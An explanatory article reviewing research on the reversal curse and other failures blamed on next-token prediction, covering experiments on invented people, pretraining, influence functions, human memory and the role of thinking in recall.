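# The reversal curse and other failures attributed to next-token prediction

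## What does next-token prediction teach a model, and what would it mean to blame it for a failure?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all the large ones, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by next-token prediction. Developers train the model to give high probability to each small piece of a text, given all the pieces before it. This method has produced systems that hold fluent conversations and solve open problems in mathematics, but researchers have also blamed it for several odd failures. The best known is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" in training may be unable to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Models also give different answers when someone reorders the facts in a problem, and some fail at a simple puzzle in which they must work out the end of the answer before the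 beginning. To judge whether left-to-right training causes any of these failures, we need to know what that training consists of and what else could cause them.

### The loss and the network

The small pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. For a text of T tokens, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

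Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If each word in "Oslo is the Norwegian capital" counts as one token, a half-trained model might, to use invented figures, give "Oslo" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, then 0.2 to "is" after "Oslo", 0.5 to "the" after "Oslo is", 0.1 to "Norwegian" and 0.4 to "capital". The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these, four in a million. Their negative natural logarithms add up to about 12.4, and training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower this total.

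The loss on "Oslo is the Norwegian capital" includes a term for predicting "Norwegian" after "Oslo is the", but none for predicting "Oslo" after "the Norwegian capital". A human reader learns this fact in both directions, but the loss measures only the forward prediction.

Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge and varied body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set, and they often add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using a score for whole answers. According to OpenAI's 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, these later stages mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created, and next-token loss is still the main measure of pretraining. On OpenAI's own code, the average loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since dropped below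 0.8. OpenAI admits that the measure is incomplete, because a model's abilities rise drastically when it writes out its thinking before it answers, while this loss stays the same.

A model can use knowledge stored in its weights during training or information supplied in context, as part of the prompt. When it relies on its weights, the original training sentence is no longer available to it. If the prompt includes the sentence about Oslo, the model can draw on its words directly. The reversal curse concerns knowledge in the weights, so an experiment that puts the fact in the prompt doesn't test for it.

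Most of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a set of numbers for every position in the text, and each layer updates them with information from other positions through a step called attention. The standard version has a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without some such rule, the model could copy the next token during training, since its input contains the full text. The mask also saves a lot of computation. One pass through a text of n tokens gives n − 1 predictions to learn from, and when generating text the model can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens.

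The causal mask and the next-token objective can be separated. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model that predicts the next token without a causal mask. The model receives only the text so far, but every position in that text can draw on every other, and the model recomputes everything from scratch for each new token. Generating n tokens therefore takes time that grows with n³ instead of n², which is a good reason not to build large models this way.

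The main alternative to next-token prediction is masked training, which hides some of the tokens in a text and trains the model to restore them using the tokens on both sides. A masked diffusion model extends this by varying the share of hidden tokens from none to all during training, so that it can write by starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several rounds (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*).

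### What the chain rule guarantees

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. This is exact for every kind of text, even detective stories, in which the ending governs the opening. A sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could therefore match any distribution over text perfectly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) sets out this defence of next-token prediction before criticising the optimism based on it.

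The defence shows that the right probabilities exist and that some predictor could represent them, but not that training on actual texts will find them. The first sentence of the detective story has a well-defined probability. Estimating it correctly may require working out who the murderer is first, and the chain rule doesn't explain how a network would learn to do that.

Experiments on token order show the gap between what a model can represent and what it learns. The chain rule can split a text's probability into single-token predictions in any order, including backwards or scrambled. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lowest achievable loss is therefore the same for every order. Any difference between two orders must come from learning.

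*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with a toy case, the 81 multiplications A × B = CD, where A and B run from 1 to 9. Reading forwards, a perfect model has a loss of about 2.2 on each factor, because the factors are random, and zero on the digits of the product. Reading "3 × 4 = 12" backwards, its loss is about 1.91 on the 2, 1.10 on the 1, 1.39 on the 4 and zero on the 3. The total is 4.4 in both directions, but the forward model has to learn to multiply and the backward model has to learn to factorise, which is a much harder computation for large numbers.

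With real text the difference is smaller. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the same 405-million-parameter transformer twice on the same data, about 27 billion tokens, once as written and once with every passage reversed. In English the forward model ended at a loss of 2.88 and the backward one at 2.902; in French the figures were 2.788 and 2.862. The forward advantage also appeared in six other languages and in other kinds of network, and in English and French it grew with the length of text the model could take in. Xue and colleagues found that a model trained on text in a scrambled order, which stayed the same throughout training, learned far more slowly than the same model trained left to right. Left to right therefore seems to be the easier order for learning ordinary prose. That counts against the general claim that it is a bad way to learn language, though it may still handle particular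 facts and tasks badly.

### Training is not writing

"Next-token prediction" names two different activities, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that much of the debate conflates them. During training, the model works under teacher forcing, which means that at every step it receives the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. A model inclined to continue "Oslo" with "lies" still receives "Oslo is" when it predicts the third word. In use, the model writes autoregressively. It picks a token, adds it to the text and conditions everything afterwards on that choice, even if the choice was wrong.

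The most famous objection to these models concerns how they generate text. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, called autoregressive language models "doomed". He argued that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, that probability is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

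The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) notes that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real decay should be slower, because only around 9% of tokens depend on distant context and most errors elsewhere do no harm. They synthesize other people's results and don't fit a curve to data. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured repetitive tasks with one right answer and also rejects the simple exponential, on all 19 of its curves, but it found that accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then collapses faster than the formula predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found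 one mechanism that would produce this pattern, which is that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. This was also true of larger models, though thinking before answering reduced the effect.

So the independence assumption fails, and for some tasks that makes things worse. The formula is also very sensitive to the error rate e, which works in the models' favour. Cutting e from 1% to 0.1% raises the length at which half the answers are still correct from 69 tokens to 693.

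The shape of the curve hardly matters for the failures discussed here, though. The compounding argument assumes a model that predicts the next token correctly 99% of the time when the text so far is correct. Such a model has already learned the task and only makes occasional mistakes in carrying it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that one could then add a program that checks each step and backtracks after an error. That program won't help if training never produced an accurate predictor. Compounding also doesn't explain these failures well. The answer to a reversal question is often just a name, which is too short for errors to accumulate, and in the look-ahead puzzle the models go wrong at the first step.

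### Changing one thing at a time

A failure in a model trained on next-token prediction has at least five possible causes, and the training objective is only one of them. The objective scores single tokens, always given the correct earlier text. A second possible cause is the causal mask, which limits what each position can compute under any objective. The training data may also state a fact in only one order, or the answer format may put the hardest step first. Finally, the model may lack the reasoning ability the question requires, in which case reading order has little to do with the failure.

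We can test what a failure depends on by changing one of these and holding the rest fixed. If the failure disappears, the thing we changed was necessary for it. Ewer and colleagues did this with the mask. They gave the model a row of n whole numbers and had it count, modulo n, the pairs whose sum with the last number is a multiple of n. A transformer without the mask learned this easily and one with the mask could not, although both were trained on next-token prediction. Someone who tried only the masked version might well have blamed the objective.

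The other possible causes can be tested the same way. Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed every passage, which changed the order of the data but not the network or the objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan changed only how answers were written in their path-finding puzzle. When they trained models to give the path from end to start, accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect on most graphs. They also replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, and the original failure remained. This rules out attention as the cause, but not one-directional processing, since Mamba also reads left to right. To test whether reasoning ability was the cause, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the knowledge and the plan that a long task needed, so that only the execution could go wrong.

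Researchers most often fail to change one factor at a time when they compare next-token models with masked diffusion models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses two transformers that are identical except for the causal mask, but trains them on different objectives. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of token order, but lists both the mask and the prediction target as remaining differences. If the diffusion model does better in such a comparison, either difference could be responsible.

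Xue and colleagues tested the effects of the objective and the mask separately. They first kept the causal mask and trained a model to predict tokens in every possible order, which is mathematically equivalent to the masked diffusion objective. This model learned more slowly at first than the left-to-right one. They then kept the any-order objective and removed the mask, and prediction improved, apparently because a causal network's prediction depends on the sequence in which it receives the known tokens, even when each token is labeled with its true position. A causal model therefore has about 9.9 million different predictions to learn for a ten-token text, compared with 5,120 without the mask. When the researchers averaged the causal model's predictions over several sequences of the same tokens, the gap closed. Their models had at most 350 million parameters, and they measured how well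 the models predicted text and how quickly and plausibly they generated it, but didn't give them tasks to solve. The experiment therefore separates the effects of the objective and the mask, but doesn't show which one matters for recalling a reversed fact or planning an answer.

Even a clean result can be hard to interpret, because a failure may require two conditions together. Suppose the data state a fact in only one order and the loss rewards only forward prediction. Adding reversed sentences might then fix the failure, and so might changing the loss, so it would be a mistake to single out either condition as the real cause. If the new loss requires the model to learn every order, the model may also still fail for a new reason, because learning every order is harder than learning one.

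## What is the reversal curse, and how was it shown?

The reversal curse takes its name from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

The entity that comes first in the training sentence is the source, and the one that comes second is the target. A forward question gives the source and asks for the target, and a reverse question does the opposite.

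### What counts as a reversal

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse using a relation R between two entities, written aRb. A model suffers from the reversal curse if it handles aRb well but has trouble with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation, which holds between b and a exactly when R holds between a and b. For example, the inverse of "has as mother" is "is the mother of", so the reversal of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise". This definition is more precise than the usual summary, that a model which learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Read literally, that summary would also count a model as failing if it didn't learn "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", which is false.

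Swapping the words works when "is" expresses identity, as in "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", because the description fits only one person. With other relations, the reverse question can have several right answers. For example, a person has one biological mother, but she may have other children.

### Invented celebrities

Outsiders don't know in which orders a model's training data state real facts, so Berglund and colleagues used invented ones. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and meant each description to fit only one person. They then split the facts at random into three groups of 30. The training sentences always put the name first in one group and the description first in another. The third group stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that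 the model could learn the general pattern that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short sentences.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these sentences, then tested them on the facts that had appeared in only one order, using ten new prompts per fact. Only exact matches counted as correct. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

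| Order in the training sentences | Prompt gives the description, answer is the name | Prompt gives the name, answer is the description |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% (forward) | 0.1% (reverse) |
| Name first | 0.0% (reverse) | 50.0% (forward) |

The middle column gives the clearest comparison. Both of its scores come from questions like "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", where the answer is always a name. Only the order of the training sentences differs, and facts were randomly assigned to each order. Comparing along a row is less clean because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name, which partly explains the 50%. Picking one of a group's 30 names at random would have scored 3.3%, so the models did no better than guessing on the reverse questions.

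An exact-match score could miss partial learning. Training might have raised the correct name from ten-thousandth to fiftieth place among the candidates without the model ever writing it. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues prompted the models with descriptions from the name-first group and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. Each test used only 30 names, so it could have missed a very small effect, but the results show no sign that training made the correct name more likely.

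The researchers also tried to fix the failure, but nothing they tried worked. They tested 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7b, a model from Meta. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 sentences, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, and the small GPT-3 then scored 99.9% on forward questions about description-first facts but still 0.0% on the reverse ones. They also tried prompt tuning, which trains only a short string of numbers placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Including paraphrases and a group of facts in both orders didn't help either. The same models could reverse a fact almost without error when it was stated in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic.

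### Reversed instructions

Thirty facts in both orders may be too few to teach a general pattern. Another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments used many more examples. They collected 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned each into an instruction. One version put the question first ("Answer this question with that answer"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. The model was then tested on the other 100 questions, for which it had seen only the instruction.

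Llama models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first and below 7% when they put the answer first. The researchers attributed even those few correct answers to chance, because a model that repeats a plausible answer from its training will occasionally be right. The answer-first models had seen a thousand demonstrations that paired an answer-first instruction with a question followed by its answer, but they didn't extend the pattern to the remaining hundred instructions.

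### Celebrities and their parents

The Tom Cruise example comes from a test on real people. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name each one's mother and father. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for a child. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though they asked ten times for each and counted one correct answer as a success.

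These well-known percentages are weaker evidence than the results on invented people, partly because they have different bases. The 79% is a share of all the parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered the forward question correctly. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%. This selection favours the forward direction even for a model with no directional bias. If such a model had an independent 79% chance of knowing each direction of a fact, the same procedure would show 100% forward and 79% in reverse.

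Selection alone wouldn't bring the score down to 33%, but the parents are also far less famous than their children. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training data contain few sentences in which the parent comes first, which would make this a case of the reversal curse, but they had no way to check. A parent's name can also be a poor clue for reasons unrelated to training order. One of the sample questions in their prompt gives Sarah Johnson as the mother of the actor Aaron Taylor-Johnson, but many women have that name, so a question about Sarah Johnson's child has no single right answer.

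Some of the failures might have been refusals. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, and the prompt included the option to answer "I don't know". Llama models without such training showed the same gap, so refusals probably don't explain the whole effect. Berglund and colleagues call the experiment "not a direct test" of the reversal curse, and that seems right.

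### Evidence from pretraining

Two other groups reported results in 2023 that make it unlikely that the failure was a quirk of fine-tuning. This was a possible explanation because language models don't acquire most of their knowledge by being fine-tuned on a few thousand sentences after training.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six facts in six sentences: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. For half of the people, training also included reverse questions with their answers, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain town. The researchers then asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half.

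Accuracy on the reverse questions was close to zero, even for the easiest version, which listed all six facts and asked only for a first name. It was still close to zero when the training data contained five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of each biography. Larger models and datasets of up to five million people didn't change the result. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name, and they point out that the questions were then no longer reverse questions.

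This test is more demanding than the one on invented celebrities because the models had learned the facts in pretraining and could learn what a reverse question requires from examples about tens of thousands of other people. The experiment changed the order of the data and kept the next-token objective throughout, so it showed that the order of the data determines what a model can recall under this objective. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude more broadly that the failure comes from left-to-right training, but they didn't test a different objective.

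Allen-Zhu and Li also gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It supplied the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, since they couldn't see GPT-4's training data. Still, this test avoids one weakness of the test on celebrities' parents. Almost every sentence in a novel both follows one sentence and precedes another, so neither side of the pairs is more famous than the other.

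The other group studied which training texts had shaped the answers of pretrained models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much one additional training text would change the probability of a particular output. They looked for the texts that most increased the probability of a model completing "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The top texts consistently mentioned the presidency before the name.

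To test this pattern, the researchers wrote texts about Zorald Pfaff, the fictional first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a text hardly affected its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, though not to zero. Deleting everything about the presidency from the name-first text did not change the remaining influence, which must therefore have come entirely from the words "Zorald Pfaff". This result agrees well with the probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured after fine-tuning.

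The effect extends beyond short facts. When a model with 52 billion parameters translated from English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had English followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order within these texts cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. The drop is smaller in the example they print, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a text with the Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English added little when it came second. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their method only estimates the effect of small changes around the model's final weights, and that a model might learn to generalise across word order through a process that only shows over a long stretch of training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, however, didn't learn to do so even after going through the whole of training.

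### Are ordinary sentences reversible?

Berglund and colleagues describe the curse partly as a failure of logic, because if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object that this principle belongs to formal logic and that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Even "night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests relentlessness. Language models learn from sentences like these, so perhaps we shouldn't expect them to treat "A is B" and "B is A" as interchangeable.

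The objection is a good one against the slogan, since a model that reversed every sentence of the form "A is B" would write a lot of nonsense. It has much less force against the experiments. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" differ in emphasis, not in who composed the piece. Weissweiler and colleagues themselves accept that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible.

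Berglund and colleagues also make a statistical argument against the models, which doesn't depend on logic. Writers often vary the order in which they state a fact, so a text that says "Hawthorne is the composer" makes it more likely that some other text says "the composer is Hawthorne". A model that had learned this pattern would give the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. It should favor the correct name even if 30 paraphrases, all with the name first, suggest that people state this particular fact in only one order. However unusual the reverse order is, the test prompt already begins with the description, so the model has to put some name after it, and the correct one is the best guess available. The paraphrases' fixed order could explain why a model would be less likely to reverse the sentence, but not why the correct name should be no likelier than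 a random one.

The word "deduce" still calls for some caution. Next-token prediction trains a model on what people write, which is not always true, and Berglund and colleagues accept that no test of outputs can directly show whether a model has drawn an inference. They measured whether a fact the model was trained on affects its answer to the reverse question.

### How people compare

People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet. Psychologists have studied this for decades using pairs of words. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) describes experiments from the 1950s and 1960s which found that people who learn the pair A–B also form the association from B to A without any training in it. Researchers mostly disagreed about whether the two associations are equally strong.

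People usually recall pairs of common words about equally well in both directions. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reviews a long series of experiments that found this regardless of the delay or the number of presentations. Two separate links of equal average strength could produce the same result, so Kahana tested each pair in both directions. Success in one direction predicted success in the other almost perfectly, as expected if people store each pair as a single unit. The GPT-3 models, by contrast, correctly answered nearly every forward question about description-first facts and almost no reverse ones.

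Human memory isn't always so symmetric. After recalling one word from a list, people are about twice as likely to recall the word that followed it next as the word that preceded it. The benefit of practice can also depend on direction. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, had people learn 60 pairs and then tested them repeatedly, switching direction each time. With unrelated words, such as "baker" and "mountain", every test improved performance on the next. With related words, such as "hunter" and "forest", a test improved performance only on later tests in the same direction. This is the closest human parallel to the reversal curse, especially since the facts in the language-model experiments also connect their terms through a meaningful relation. But performance on the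 related pairs didn't drop when the direction first changed. People started out about equally good in both directions and then improved separately in each, whereas the models never began to learn the reverse direction.

Many of these experiments may have trained both directions by accident. Popov and colleagues, for example, showed both words on the screen together, so people could read them in either order. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, removed this possibility. Their participants saw one picture, waited a second after it vanished, and then chose its partner from two others. On some trials the wrong option was a picture that had been correct when the roles were reversed, so anyone who had learned the reverse association would tend to choose it. Accuracy was 58% on these trials and 75% on comparable trials without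 such an option. The 20 participants had evidently learned the reverse association even though it lowered their scores. In an earlier version of the task, without the delay, pigeons showed no such effect.

Monkeys also seem to learn in one direction. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which humans and monkeys learned that one stimulus follows another. Human brains showed a surprise response to wrong pairings in either direction, but monkey brains showed one only in the direction they had learned. Reversing an association may therefore be a less basic skill than it seems to people.

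The comparison with language models is still imperfect. In most of these experiments, people recall a pair they saw earlier in the same session, and they may remember seeing it. A language model that answers from its weights has no such memory.

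## Do current models lack the reversed fact, or fail to reach it?

In the experiments on invented people, models answered almost no reverse questions correctly. Recent chatbots do much better on real facts, but they still fail on some. A model that can't name a woman's son may have no stored link from her name to his, or it may have the link and fail to use it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that models fail to reach the reversed fact rather than lack it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact connects two entities, and the order in which the article mentions them determines whether a question is forward (the researchers call it "direct") or reverse. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, so asking for the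 band's bassist is a forward question and asking for Paterson's band is a reverse question.

The researchers first checked whether each model had stored the fact. They gave it the article's text up to where the second entity appears, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. If more than half of its answers to either prompt were right, they counted the fact as encoded. The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. With thinking switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on forward questions and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions.

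The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four answers. Nine of them scored higher on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Thinking before answering raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two.

The nine-point gap isn't comparable with the gap between 97% and 0% for invented people, because one Wikipedia article doesn't show what order the facts took in the rest of the training data. A music magazine may well have introduced Paterson first and then named his band, and a model trained on that article has learned the "reverse" fact forwards. Some reverse questions also contain clues. Several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question specifies the one directed by Paola Cortellesi, and a model could get from the director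 to the film without reversing anything. The test for encoded facts runs only forwards, which favours forward questions, though this can't matter much for GPT-5, since it passed on nearly every fact.

### Recognition can work forwards

Calderon and colleagues reason that a model without a reverse link should fail reverse questions in every format. They conclude that the link exists in both directions and only recall fails, because the models can recognise the right answer among four options.

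However, the options supply the names from which the model learned to recall the fact. For the question about Paterson, they are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can recall, in the direction it learned, who played bass in each band and choose the band that matches. It doesn't have to write down these steps, because it processes all four options before it answers. It could retrieve facts about each band at the position of the band's name and then compare them with the question. We would therefore expect models to succeed in multiple choice with or without a reverse link.

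Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) better separate the two explanations in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' sentences about invented people, some with the name first and some with the description first, then asked open and multiple-choice questions. The scores for Llama 2 13B are typical. Open-question scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the reply. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

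| Order in the training sentences | Open question, answer is the description | Open question, answer is the name | Multiple choice, answer is the description | Multiple choice, answer is the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 95.6% | 2.2% | 66.8% | 70.3% |
| Description first | 5.7% | 91.0% | 25.5% | 27.8% |

When given a list of options, the models recognised facts they had learned name first but did no better than guessing on those they had learned description first. This was true even when the question gave the description and the right name was among the options. Without the options, they answered the same question almost perfectly. If training had stored a link that worked in both directions, it shouldn't have mattered for recognition whether the name or the description came first.

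To explain this result, Lin and colleagues propose that models start their recall from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, that fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. In tests on real celebrities, using models without extra training, the figure was always above 90%. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. The researchers also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affected the answer through the attention layers, and found that names had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

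A habit of starting from names when recalling facts would explain all the results in the table. With this habit, a model could retrieve name-first facts in both kinds of multiple-choice question, but not description-first facts. When an open question asks for a name, the model has to start from the description. The habit was hard to train away. Going through the training data 20 times instead of three didn't help, and neither did adding multiple-choice questions with answers about other invented people. Its cause is still unknown. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor test of what a model has stored, since a model can answer correctly without a reverse link and can also fail on a fact it knows.

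In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) tested forward checking on real people. They used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which rarely named one of the parent's actual children when asked to complete "[parent]'s child is". For each of 512 parents, they scored 64 possible children in two ways. The forward score was the probability of the parent's name after "[child]'s parent is". The reverse score was the probability of the child's name after "[parent]'s child is", corrected for how likely that name is anyway. Forward scoring picked an actual child 87.9% of the time and reverse scoring 73.4%. When they searched their whole collection of names instead of a short list, the figures were 66.2% and 39.1%.

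For Susana Dosamantes, Paulina Rubio's mother, reverse scoring ranked Diego Luna first, or Odiseo Bichir after the correction, while forward scoring ranked Rubio first. A model can identify an answer by checking it forwards even though it would almost never produce that answer.

The reverse scores are still far above the roughly 2% expected from guessing among 64 names, so these models hold some information in the reverse direction. That information may not have come from forward sentences, because some of the training texts probably name the parent first. Shared surnames also make many of the answers easier to guess. Seo and Lim trained smaller models on the answers that each method chose, and those trained on the forward choices scored 13 to 15 points higher. The gap was 22 to 29 points for parents and children with different surnames.

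The children in this test were the well-known ones, with their own Wikipedia articles. When Seo and Lim collected 1,024 facts about well-known parents and obscure children, the result switched, and sentences that began with the parent worked best. The two sets also differ in era and kinds of names, so fame may not be the only cause. But the switch fits Berglund and colleagues' suspicion about Tom Cruise's mother, that texts rarely begin with the less famous person.

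### With the fact in the prompt

Models reverse a fact much more reliably when it is in the prompt than when they learned it through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash both ways, either fine-tuning it on 3,600 training examples about invented people or putting the same examples in its prompt. They then gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The model was right almost every time with the examples in its prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

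Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always preferred names it had been trained to predict after a description, whatever the description was. The correct answers were names that had only appeared before descriptions in training.

This result is also relevant to recognition. Lampinen and colleagues measured the probabilities of the candidate names without showing them to the model. Lin and colleagues showed the names, and their models chose the right one for 65% to 78% of the facts learned name first. The comparison is rough because the models and training differ, but forward checking predicts this pattern. Forward checking works only when the prompt contains the name, whereas a stored reverse link should raise the right name's probability either way.

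The advantage of the prompt was smaller in a test with 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better than chance on some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of 110 categories of animals and objects with made-up names. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped the model make these reversals. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and can use that to infer that eagles are birds.

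Direction can matter even when the facts are in the prompt. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a model trained to follow chains of lookups in a table in its prompt. The model learned almost perfectly to find each entry on the left and read its partner on the right, but it stalled when it had to find each entry on the right and read its partner on the left. Writing out the inverse table, so that each lookup ran from left to right, solved the problem. A large model can easily reverse one fact in its prompt, but it may not easily reverse several in a row.

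### What thinking adds

Thinking almost closed GPT-5's gap, either by reaching a stored reverse link or by finding the answer another way. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied why thinking helps with simple factual questions that need no chain of reasoning, though it didn't test reversal. It sampled up to 100 answers per question from models whose thinking can be switched on and off. For one model, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer, so it produced some right answers that repeated sampling without thinking would hardly ever have found.

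Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy over no thinking from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Recalling related facts also helped. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when it first listed the kings. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it that list without the statement containing the answer.

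Relying on recalled facts can lead to wrong answers. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 26.4% of the time when the thinking contained a false fact, compared with 41.4% when all the recalled facts were true. On the second set, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%. Some of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller difference when they compared different attempts at the same question.

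None of this requires a reverse link. In their thinking, the models often listed candidate answers, which they could check forwards. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this approach on reversal itself. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities, then trained it with reinforcement learning to think about what it had learned. The test covered 30 people whose names had always come before their descriptions. Without thinking, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts. It was able to write the names, because they had also trained it to produce random ones from the set.

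With thinking, the model succeeded some of the time. In one successful attempt, the question asked for a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model first rejected Cassidy Hammond, the architect of a floating city, then the hoverboard racer Tessa Montgomery and more than a dozen others, considering some of them twice. Each check went from the name to the description, as in training. Multiple choice allows the same strategy, but here the model had to propose the candidates itself. The strategy fails if the model never proposes the right name or misremembers its description. Accuracy on the first attempt stayed low, and the model did much better with the training examples in its prompt.

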